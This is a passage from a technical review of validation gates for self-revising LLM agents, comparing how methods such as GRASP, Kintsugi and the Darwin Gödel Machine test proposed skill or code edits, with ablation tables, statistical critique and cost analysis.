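Cao and colleagues tested whether the policy file holds the agent's ability by keeping the finished file fixed and changing what used it. GPT-4o played the games without the file, with the file's contents in the prompt, or with tools for looking up individual entries. They compared these agents with the usual executor, which runs the rules directly.

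| What chooses the actions | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the knowledge base | 39.5% | 21% | 53% |
| GPT-4o with the knowledge base in its prompt | 50.0% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-4o with lookup tools | 97.8% | 36% | 97% |
| Kintsugi's executor | 100% | 52% | 100% |

With lookup tools, GPT-4o came close to the executor in ALFWorld and TextCraft, so the file contains most of what an agent needs there. The same knowledge helped much less when given as one long text. In ALFWorld's 23 heating games, the agent won eight with the text, five without it, and 21 with lookup tools. In WebShop, the text worked better than the tools, perhaps because comparing products is easier when all the relevant rules are in view.

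However, the agent without the knowledge base is a weak baseline. ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions, won 76.9% of the same ALFWorld games with the same version of GPT-4o. So GPT-4o did much worse with the knowledge base in its prompt (50%) than with a better prompt and no knowledge base.

The access test is about where the knowledge is and what can use it. It doesn't show how the rules were produced, because a file with the same rules would give the same results even if nobody had tested any of the edits.

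### Why these results do not isolate the gate

Cao and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from other papers. The scores match those of Wen and colleagues, who ran every method on GPT-4o and gave the methods that learn from experience 50 practice tasks outside the test set. Kintsugi's main policies came from the stronger GPT-5.5, and its progress was measured by wins on the 134 test games after each round. Its seven-game lead could come from the proposer, the executor or the use of the test games, as well as from the gate.

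Dual Memory, Kintsugi's closest rival, also gates part of its policy. It turns failed actions into rules that block similar actions, then checks each rule against the recorded runs and discards any that would have blocked even one successful action. This check is a strict regression test on recorded actions. Dual Memory then repeatedly picks the remaining rule that catches the most failures not yet covered.

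Kintsugi includes no run without the gate. When GPT-4o was the proposer, the gate accepted all ten edits after testing each on the same games used for the final score. Applying those edits untested would have produced the same file, so the gate's power to reject had no effect in that run, though the verifier may still have helped by reporting which parts of the policy were missing.

The gate rejected some edits in other runs, such as the rule to always open containers. Cao and colleagues explain why those edits looked harmful but do not compare the final policy with one that kept them.

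### GRASP with and without its gate

Moll and colleagues ran the missing comparison for GRASP, which edits a library of at most ten written skills. They divided the patient-record tasks of MedAgentBench into 96 for learning, 80 for validation and 64 for the final test, and kept another 60 from two task types absent from training. The agent went through the learning tasks five times. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, its final score rose from 40.6% without skills to 88.8% with the full method.

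Moll and colleagues then changed one part at a time. The table gives average test scores and their standard deviations across runs.

| Version of GRASP | Test score |
|---|---|
| Full method, four proposals per batch | 88.8 ± 5.8 |
| Full method, one proposal per batch | 73.4 ± 23.1 |
| No grouping of failures by cause | 84.4 ± 3.1 |
| No regression budget | 81.8 ± 1.8 |
| Gate tests only tasks that used to fail | 80.2 ± 13.7 |
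| Edits can only add skills | 80.2 ± 9.4 |
| Gate's results ignored, proposer picks from four | 70.8 ± 14.0 |
| Gate's results ignored, random pick from four | 67.2 ± 10.2 |
| No gate, all four proposals applied | 63.5 ± 3.9 |
| No gate, one proposal applied | 40.1 ± 11.3 |
| No skills | 40.6 ± 3.9 |

Without the gate, an agent that applied one proposal per batch did no better than an agent with no skills. Applying all four proposals raised the score to 63.5%, 25 points below the full method. Every version that kept the gate and the four proposals scored above 80%, even when the gate checked only for repairs, so having a test mattered more than which acceptance rule it used.

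The most informative comparison is with the two versions that did not use the gate's results to choose an edit. Both generated four candidates and ran the same tests as the full method, so they used as much computation, but one chose the edit the proposer preferred and the other chose at random. The full method scored 18 points higher than the first and about 22 points higher than the second. Since the proposals and test runs were otherwise the same, this difference comes from acting on the test results.

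It is hard to explain why picking one of four proposals at random led to a score of 67.2% while using a single untested proposal led to 40.1%, since both methods add one unchecked edit to the library per batch. GRASP writes proposals for the most common type of failure first, so a lone proposal always addresses that type, while a random pick covers a wider range. This might account for the gap. Chance could also contribute, because each version had only three runs and scores varied by ten points or more between runs.

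The ungated versions still had some checks. After each pass through the learning tasks, the system scored the agent on the validation set, and at the end it restored the version with the best score. An agent that always kept its latest library might have done worse, so the table may understate the value of testing.

The ablations all used gpt-oss-120b. The full method also raised four other models' scores on the same benchmark by 17 to 40 points compared with using no skills, but nobody has measured how much of those gains depends on the gate.

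### Choosing among several proposals

With the gate in place, going from one proposal per batch to four raised the score by about 15 points. Eight proposals scored 84.4%, slightly lower than the score with four. Moll and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of test tasks is too small for this many candidates, though the drop is within the variation between runs.

One proposal per batch may be too few. Training had ten batches, and with four proposals per batch the gate accepted an edit in six or seven of them. If a single proposal has the same one-in-three chance of staying within the regression budget as each of the four, the gate can accept only about three edits per run, and fewer once it also requires a net gain. A run's success then depends heavily on whether any of those few edits is useful, which fits the large standard deviation of 23 points.

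More proposals also raised the ungated agent's score. It applied all four, so it made up to 40 edits during training instead of ten. Its improvement came from more editing, whereas the gated agent benefited from having several proposals to choose from.

### Giving other methods the same gate

To test whether their gate also helps other self-revising agents, Moll and colleagues added it to five methods, using the same model and tasks. Sequential memory writes a correction note after every failure, and batch memory does so after every batch. ExpeL compares failed runs with successful ones and keeps a list of rules. SkillX extracts skills from successful runs, and Evo-MedAgent retrieves past cases and general lessons. In the table, "familiar" means new tasks of the types seen in training, and "new" means tasks of the two types excluded from training.

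| Method | No gate: familiar / new | Gate, usual number of proposals: familiar / new | Gate, four proposals: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential memory | 41.2 / 16.7 | 45.6 / 17.3 | 49.2 / 15.0 |
| Batch memory | 34.4 / 13.0 | 49.4 / 13.7 | 62.2 / 22.0 |
| ExpeL | 49.1 / 12.0 | 52.2 / 12.0 | 55.9 / 13.3 |
| SkillX | 53.1 / 21.3 | 57.5 / 20.0 | 55.9 / 19.3 |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8 / 31.3 | 69.4 / 30.7 | 55.7 / 26.1 |
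| GRASP | 40.1 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 50.9 | 88.8 / 56.3 |

With one proposal, the usual number for each method, the gate improved all five methods on familiar task types, by between 1.6 and 15 points. It made almost no difference on new types, where the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.7. GRASP gained 33 points on familiar types and 24 on new ones from the same gate. Using four proposals helped batch memory, but Evo-MedAgent's score fell to 12 points below its ungated version.

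Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to what the gate controls. The memory methods keep adding text, so old or irrelevant notes stay in the agent's context even when each addition passed a test. GRASP's library has a fixed maximum size, and an edit can rewrite or remove a skill. They argue that the gate improves performance on new task types only when it controls a small, editable library like this.

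The account fits the contrast with the memory methods, but ExpeL is a problem for it. ExpeL's list is also bounded and editable, since it holds at most 20 rules and the model can edit or remove them, yet ExpeL scored only 13.3% on new task types with the gate and four proposals. Its proposals often led to the same few versions of the list, so the gate had fewer to choose from. Its rules are also shorter than GRASP's skills, each of which has a trigger, an instruction and an example that contrasts a failed run with a corrected one. Some skills also include a step for checking the result.

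The maximum library size may not matter much either, since GRASP's finished libraries averaged five skills, half the number allowed. There is better evidence that the ability to revise and remove skills matters, because the version that could only add them scored 8.6 points lower. But that experiment reports scores only on familiar task types, so it doesn't test the part of the account about new ones.

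Moll and colleagues checked 106 libraries for leaked answers, which would be a simpler explanation for GRASP's high scores. Leakage was possible because the proposer sees the expected answers to the learning tasks. They searched for answers from every set of tasks and found none from the validation or test sets in the instructions, apart from a few general constants such as a factor for converting calcium units. Memorised answers from the learning tasks would also be of little use on new task types.

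The proposer's ability also matters. With a library written by GPT-5.4, gpt-oss-120b scored 77.8% on new types of task, compared with 56.3% with its own library, but its score on familiar types fell from 88.8% to 76.0%. The other five methods did not benefit in this way when GPT-5.4 did the writing. Moll and colleagues credit the gate for this contrast, but the other methods in that experiment both lacked a gate and differed from GRASP in how they write and store advice.

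### Five rounds of growing skill libraries

GRASP's comparison focuses on the final score, whereas *When Self-Evolution Backfires* follows two agents round by round as they collect skills for command-line tasks. One agent accepts every skill the proposer writes. The other uses Shang and colleagues' gates, which check each skill individually and then choose a set that works well together.

| Round | Ungated: tasks solved | Ungated: skills | Gated: tasks solved | Gated: skills |
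|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The ungated agent improved quickly but then lost most of its gain, finishing barely ahead of an agent with three hand-written skills and no self-revision, which solved 46%. The gated agent was slightly behind the ungated one in the second round, when its gates held back some useful skills, but it kept improving. The gap was widest on the 17 hardest tasks, where the gated agent ended at 59% and the ungated one at 35%, a difference of about four tasks.

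These curves are based on only 50 tasks, and their wide confidence intervals overlap in the middle rounds. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that chance could not produce one curve that rises throughout and another that rises and then falls. This claim is too strong. If the 50 tasks are a random sample, the final gap of 22 points is about 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the gated agent was better at that point. But the ungated agent's 12-point fall from its peak is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the gated agent's 10-point lead over that peak is about 1.1. A task-by-task comparison might be more precise, since both agents attempted the same tasks, but the totals alone do not establish that the ungated agent improved and then declined.

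A bigger problem is that the proposer wrote its skills from attempts at the same 50 tasks used to calculate these scores, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Shang and colleagues call the scores an optimistic upper bound. On 25 tasks that weren't used to write or test skills, the gated library raised the same underlying model's score from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. The ungated library has no reported score on those 25 tasks, so the two libraries can't be compared on them.

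Shang and colleagues also tested both libraries on 200 short tasks from another benchmark, each of which asks for a single command. The gated library scored 69.0% and the ungated one 65.5%, compared with 57.5% for the three hand-written skills. The gap between the libraries shrank from 22 points to 3.5, a difference of seven tasks that could easily be due to chance. Shang and colleagues explain that short tasks use few skills and leave less room for bad advice to cause trouble. Part of the original gap may also have been specific to the tasks the agents had learned from.

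They also removed each check in turn and repeated the five rounds:

| Version of the gates | Tasks solved | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review of the content by a language model | 68% | 40 |
| No choice of skills as a set | 64% | 58 |
| No replay of tasks with each skill | 62% | 45 |

The two checks that run the agent had the largest effects. Without the replay, the library gained only eight skills but performance fell by ten points, which suggests that the gate's benefit did not come merely from keeping the library small. The format check made a difference of one task, perhaps because the model that reads the skills can ignore or repair a badly formatted one. With 50 tasks, though, the data cannot establish Shang and colleagues' conclusion that every check is necessary.

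Format checks can matter more when the format determines how a skill runs. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) stores skills as networks of linked steps, and its gate rejects networks with missing steps or circular dependencies. The paper reports that removing any one of its five checks, including the structural ones, lowered performance by 1.5 to 14.7 points.

### Improvement or prevention of harm

A large gap between gated and ungated agents can arise because the gated agent improves a lot or because the ungated one gets much worse. The ungated agent got much worse in an experiment with web-search questions in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026). The skills in this paper are small programs that detect risky situations and then change the agent's next action or add advice, for example by making the agent search again before it answers.

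With a fixed set of skills, the agent answered 59.3% of the questions correctly. When it added new skills without checking them, its score fell to 36.3%. It scored 48.8% when the only check was that a new skill runs, and 47.2% when the only check was a review by another language model. With both checks it scored 60.3%, which is 24 points higher than with unchecked revision but only one point higher than with the fixed set. On mathematics problems, checked revision scored 2.7 points higher than the fixed set.

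In GRASP, by contrast, the agent started with no skills and the gated version ended 48 points higher. How much gated revision can improve on an unedited agent depends on how many good edits the proposer can still propose. Comparing it only with ungated revision can therefore exaggerate the benefit, so a study should also include the unedited agent.

Another way to check a gate is to test an edit it rejected. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) does this for an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. Two rounds of accepted edits raised the agent's score on 40 test tasks from 66% to 80%. In the third round, its score on 20 separate validation tasks fell from 88% to 80%, so the gate rejected 52 new entries. The rejected version scored 75.5% on the test tasks, less than the 80% from before that round, which supports the decision. This is only one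 decision, but each score averages five runs and the gate did not use the test tasks.

Other rejections may make little difference. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined 18 rejected updates and found that none had a clear effect, good or bad, on the development tasks. Accepted updates broke 9.5% of the tasks the agent had previously solved on every attempt, while rerunning an unchanged agent broke 25.9%. The paper presents this as evidence that gated updates preserve existing abilities. But a gate that selects candidates with few failures also tends to accept those that did well by chance. If the 9.5% was measured on the same runs the gate used to decide, some of the advantage comes from selection, and new runs would be needed to measure how much.

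### What the edit format contributes

Several experiments suggest that executable rules help more than written advice. On the web-search questions, the agent with skill programs scored 51.0%, compared with 20.5% for an agent with text-only skills and 31.2% for a standard agent without skills. In coding and mathematics, programs beat text by only two to three points. Programs can force a change in behaviour that a model might not make on advice alone, which is most useful when the model keeps making the same mistake, such as answering too early.

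Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern on 50 ALFWorld games. Their agent won 88% without rules about which actions are possible, 84% with written rules in its prompt, and 94% with rules that ran as programs. The highest and lowest results differ by only five games, but Kintsugi's access test gave a similar result. GPT-4o scored 50% when it read the knowledge base, and the executor that ran the knowledge base scored 100%.

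The operations available to the proposer can also matter. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to edit skills and found that performance dropped clearly when the model could no longer merge or prune them. GRASP lost 8.6 points when it could only add skills. Together, these results are fair evidence that a proposer should be able to consolidate and delete. No study has compared typed edits with free-form ones using the same gate and executor, so it is still unclear whether a typed format like Kintsugi's improves the final policy.

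The case for validation is the strongest of the three. In GRASP, acting on the test results raised scores by about 18 to 22 points with the number of proposals and the computation held constant. The web-search and command-line experiments also favour checked edits, but neither controls for computation in this way. *SAGE* reports an advantage over SkillOpt's rule, but this compares two gates and does not show how much either improves on having none.

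Proposing several candidates added about 15 points in GRASP, but the evidence comes from one model and one benchmark, and the same change hurt Evo-MedAgent's performance. The gains from the gate and from extra candidates can't simply be summed, since GRASP's gate added 33 points with one proposal and 25 with four. Extra proposals are most useful when something can tell the good ones from the bad. For Kintsugi, the access test suggests that the executable format contributed a lot, but how much the gate contributed to the perfect ALFWorld score is unknown.

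## What gating costs and where it adds little

A gated system can spend most of its computation on testing edits. In GRASP, the agent makes about 117 calls to the language model to work through a batch of 48 learning tasks. Writing the proposals takes about six more calls, and testing them takes 411. Moll and colleagues arrive at that number as

$$36 \times (1 + 3.68) \times 2.44 \approx 411,$$

where 36 is the number of test tasks, $1 + 3.68$ counts the current library and the average number of proposals per batch, and 2.44 is the average number of calls per task. The simplest memory methods skip this testing, but they leave the deployed agent with much more text to read:

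| Method | Calls to write advice | Calls to test it | Total calls per batch | Advice at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential memory | 28 | 0 | 145 | 34,500 tokens |
| ExpeL | 14 | 0 | 131 | 1,200 tokens |
| Evo-MedAgent | 96 | 0 | 213 | 53,100 tokens |
| GRASP | 6 | 411 | 534 | 5,600 tokens |

GRASP makes about 3.7 times as many training calls as sequential memory, or 3,890 extra calls over its ten batches. If each extra call has 10,000 input tokens, the total is about 39 million. The deployed agent reads about 29,000 fewer tokens per call than it would with sequential memory, so it makes up the difference after roughly 1,350 calls, or 550 tasks. ExpeL's list is even shorter than GRASP's library, so compared with ExpeL, the extra testing improves accuracy but doesn't save tokens in deployment.

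The number of calls also depends on how often the gate runs. Sequential memory changes its notes after every failed task, and testing four versions of each change took 12,065 calls per batch and raised its score by eight points. Evo-MedAgent took 21,060 calls, and its score fell.

Kintsugi's ten GPT-4o edits took 1,474 games to test, about 147 per edit. Cao and colleagues run the policy as ordinary code, so neither these games nor the deployed agent needs calls to a language model. The same number of trials would be much slower on a physical robot, taking about five days at five minutes each.

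### Spending less on tests

Each time Kintsugi's applier rejects an edit, it saves a pass through 134 games, so the saving from running quick checks first depends on how many edits fail them. All ten of GPT-4o's edits passed the applier, so the check saved no games in that run. In Ling and colleagues' system, about 11% of the proposed code changes failed to run, and the rest still needed a comparison with the existing code.

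A gate can also test in stages. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues first try each new coding agent on ten software problems. If it can still edit code, they add 50 more. They test an agent on a total of 200 only if it solves over 40% of these 60 problems and ranks among the best two so far. If 20 of 80 agents stop after ten problems, 50 stop after 60, and ten reach 200, testing takes 5,200 attempts instead of 16,000. Even with staged tests, one run of the system takes about two weeks.

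Changing GRASP's settings can also reduce testing, and in this experiment it worked better to test less often than to test each edit on fewer tasks. Cutting the test from 36 tasks to 16 would remove more than half of the testing calls, but it lowered the final score from 88.8% to 82.3%. Doubling the test to 72 tasks did not improve the score. Doubling the batch to 96 learning tasks halved the number of batches and lowered the score by only 1.8 points, well within the variation between runs.

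Another option is to test several edits together. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* to improve a customer service agent that runs on an open 12-billion-parameter model. The same model writes rules for the agent's skills, and reinforcement learning separately trains the model's weights. The gate tests up to four edits as a group, on about 16 tasks that the agent failed and 16 that it always solved. It runs the old and new versions six times each on every task, which takes about 380 conversations per group. Testing each edit alone would have taken several times as many.

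A group of rules can include a harmful one whose effect is hidden by the other rules' gains. The system therefore removes a rule if a task loses at least four of its successes and the agent cites that rule in its reasoning in at least two of the failed conversations. It removed five rules this way. One of them had extended a procedure for basic economy tickets to other cabins, and the agent cited it in all six failed conversations on the task it broke.

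Gating also means rerunning the old version, even when its earlier results are on file, because the system chose the tasks based on those results. They therefore understate how well the old version does on tasks it failed and overstate how well it does on tasks it solved. On a rerun without any edits, the agent's success on the tasks it had always solved fell from 100% to 92.9%, and its success on the failed tasks rose by 4.4 points. Relying on the old results would have reversed 22 of the 60 decisions to keep or reject a group.

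### Good edits that the gate rejects

A gate also has a cost that no count of test runs includes, because it sometimes rejects edits that would have helped. Suppose an edit wins three of 100 tasks and loses none. With wins and losses weighted equally, SAGE's paired test gives

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.125.$$

An edit that breaks no tasks must fix at least five to pass a 5% significance test, so a sound edit can still fail. If an edit truly repairs 3% of all tasks and breaks none, it has about an 18% chance of fixing at least five in a test bank of 100 tasks, and about a 95% chance in a bank of 300. A strict gate with a small test bank will therefore reject most small improvements.

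GRASP used a looser rule than a 5% significance test, and its accepted edits together more than doubled the agent's score. Its gate accepted only 16% of proposed edits, but the median accepted edit beat the threshold by just three tasks, a net gain of three or four. Even without any losses, such a gain has a $p$ of 0.125 or 0.06, so a 5% test would have rejected about half of the edits that GRASP accepted. Weak evidence for each edit can be enough when most mistakes do little harm and later edits can correct them.

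Zhang, Ren and colleagues report that their system produced 220 edits over two rounds. Ten failed the code checks and 30 failed the model's own review. The remaining 180 went to the tests in 60 groups, and the gate kept 27 of the groups. The final skills contain 51 rules, but this is not the number of accepted edits, because some edits rewrote or deleted existing rules.

No one knows how many of the rejected edits were good, but Zhang, Ren and colleagues estimate the gate's error rates by simulation. The group test would keep 81% of groups of edits that halved the failure rate on half of the failed tasks, and 31% of groups that had no effect. A validation gate then tests the whole set of rules. If the set fails, the system builds another from the same starting point and tries once more. The table gives the estimated chance of acceptance, assuming both sets have the same true effect on a score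 that combines average success with consistency.

| True change in score | One attempt | With a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 points | 10% | 19% |
| None | 50% | 75% |
| +0.5 points | 67% | 89% |
| +1 point | 81% | 96% |
| +2 points | 96% | 99.8% |

Most of the small improvements that fail the first time pass on the second attempt, but allowing that attempt nearly doubles the chance of accepting a harmful set of edits. Running more trials reduces both kinds of error. Using relevant tasks also helps. When Xu and colleagues used fixed or random batches instead, often no edit passed.

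### Changes that pay off later

Some edits, called stepping stones, lower the score at first but are useful because they make a better policy possible later. Suppose a coding agent can replace only whole files and solves 40% of its tasks. One edit gives it a tool for replacing single lines, but the agent keeps miscounting the lines and its score falls to 36%. A second edit adds line numbers to the display, and the score rises to 48%. A gate that keeps only one policy and requires every edit to improve on it would reject the first edit and might never reach the second.

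The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of a single current agent. A new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In each round, the system picks an agent to modify. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

In 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A gate that rejected every drop in score would have cut off this line at round 4, though another line might have reached a similar score.

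The dips are weaker evidence than they appear, because a score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points. A small drop could be due to chance, so a strict gate might have rejected an agent that was as good as its parent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks. That version always modified its most recent working agent, whatever its score, so one bad change made later progress harder. A gate would have kept the better parent. The comparison therefore shows that an archive beats an ungated chain of edits, but not whether it beats a well-designed gate with a single incumbent.

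Agents' own scores may be a poor guide to which ones in an archive to develop further. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding, notes that the original relies on better coders also being better at improving themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity.

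Suppose each agent in the following example attempts 100 tasks:

| Agent | Its own score | Scores of its three descendants | Success across the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 40%, 41%, 42% | 42.0% |
| B | 38% | 44%, 47%, 50% | 44.8% |

A gate that keeps the best scorer would have chosen A over B before B had any descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would now tend to expand B's clade. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine describes each clade's success rate by a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution, and expands the clade with the highest value. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes the highest and it gets another chance.

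A theorem supports this approach by showing that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true clade value is enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from a limited number of descendants. If an agent has no descendants, the system can use only the agent's own score.

### Exploring in private

An archive and a strict gate can work together if only the gate controls which agent people use. The search can keep weak and even broken agents in an isolated environment, where a bad edit wastes computation but affects no one. It periodically submits its best agent for deployment, and the gate compares that agent with the deployed version on both new tasks and the full protected bank. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine implemented the first half of this approach by running every agent in a sandbox and deploying none of them.

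This arrangement lets the search pass through temporarily worse policies without exposing users to them. It also requires fewer strict tests, since the gate is applied to a few finalists instead of every intermediate edit. A finalist may be much better than the current policy, which makes the improvement easier to detect. The new tasks are essential because, after a long search, part of the winner's score is usually due to luck.

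The nominated agent may differ from the incumbent by dozens of edits, which are hard for a person to review. If the agent breaks a protected task, it is also harder to tell which edit was responsible. When people need to understand the policy, it may be better to use the archive to find an improvement, then split it into small edits and submit those to the gate.

### Where gating made little difference

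A gate can only filter the edits it receives, so it adds little when none of them addresses the agent's problem. GRASP raised the score on ALFWorld by 28.4 points and on WebShop by 20.6, but by only 0.9 points on a set of operating-system tasks, from 48.6% to 49.5%. With 35 test tasks, that is less than one extra success per run. Moll and colleagues' explanation is that household and shopping tasks repeat the same few patterns, whereas an agent at a command line can type almost anything, and a lesson from one task rarely applies to the next.

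Policy edits cannot fix every failure. On a harder version of the patient-record benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 70.5% without skills and 70.3% with GRASP. It often used up its limit of eight actions while paging through search results, and none of the methods solved this problem. The gate also did not protect types of task that it never tested. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, success on new types of task in this benchmark fell from 83.6% to 67.0%, though the result varied widely between runs.

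Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, studied when such improvements disappear. They applied the same editing procedure to coding agents in eight programming languages with three models. The procedure kept one version at a time and rejected or reverted edits that made it worse. After three rounds, most of the 24 combinations had improved on the starting version. But Python showed almost no gain with any model, and GPT-5-mini gained little in any language.

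The edits mainly corrected avoidable mistakes, such as submitting code that did not compile or failing to run the relevant test. The agents already avoided most of these mistakes in Python. GPT-5-mini also made few of them, and its remaining failures came from looking in the wrong place or writing the wrong repair. A written rule that reminds a model to run a test does not give it the ability to find a difficult fault. Yang and colleagues did not run the procedure without its checks, so these results show the limits of gated editing but do not measure the effect of the gate itself.

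In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026), a small language model solved 164 programming problems and then reviewed its own answers. It scored slightly higher without the gate than with it. Unlike the other gates, this one determines whether the model attempts a revision, and it skips the revision if the first answer contains a complete block of code. It doesn't test whether the revised answer is better.

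| Second step | Problems fixed | Problems broken | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95.1% |
| Ordinary review, no gate | 2 | 0 | 96.3% |
| Cautious review, with gate | 0 | 0 | 95.1% |
| Forced rewrite, no gate | 4 | 51 | 66.5% |
| Forced rewrite, with gate | 0 | 1 | 94.5% |

The scores of 96.3% and 95.1% differ by two problems, which could easily be chance. The gate skipped revision on 163 of the 164 problems, so it could hardly help. With the prompt that forced a rewrite, the same gate prevented nearly all the damage, but it did so by skipping revisions, which also gives up the repairs. A gate with perfect tests could have kept the forced rewrite's four repairs and rejected its 51 failures, for a score of 97.6%. That is only 2.5 points above the first answers, because just eight of those were wrong.

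### When testing is worth the cost

Whether to gate an edit is partly a question of expected costs. Let $q$ be the share of proposed edits that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the gate catches, and $H$ the loss that a harmful edit would cause before someone removed it. Let $C$ be the cost of testing one edit, $m$ the share of good edits that the gate wrongly rejects, and $B$ the value of a good edit. Treating every edit as either good or harmful, the gate pays for itself when

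$$q\,d\,H > C + (1-q)\,m\,B.$$

Suppose 30% of edits are harmful and the gate catches 90% of them but also rejects 20% of the good ones. A test costs \$20 and a good edit is worth \$400. If a harmful edit would cost a company \$1,000 before anyone noticed, the gate prevents an average loss of \$270 per proposal and costs \$76 in testing and lost improvements. If the agent's only user would notice the fault at once and undo it at a cost of \$20, the gate prevents an average loss of \$5.40 for the same \$76 and is not worth running.

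Recurring tasks increase $H$ and $B$, because the agent applies each edit many times but the developers test it only once. A reliable success signal raises $d$ and lowers $m$. Without one, a gate may reject good edits almost as often as bad ones. Trials that take little time and compute reduce $C$, and developers can run enough of them to detect small improvements. When trials take a lot of time or compute and the agent works in a sandbox, it makes more sense to check only that new versions run, keep several of them, and save the strict test for a version that people will use.

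Average results are a poor guide to how strict a gate should be when a single mistake could be disastrous. The people responsible for an agent that changes medication orders may reasonably choose a gate that rejects most good edits, even if a looser one would do better on average.
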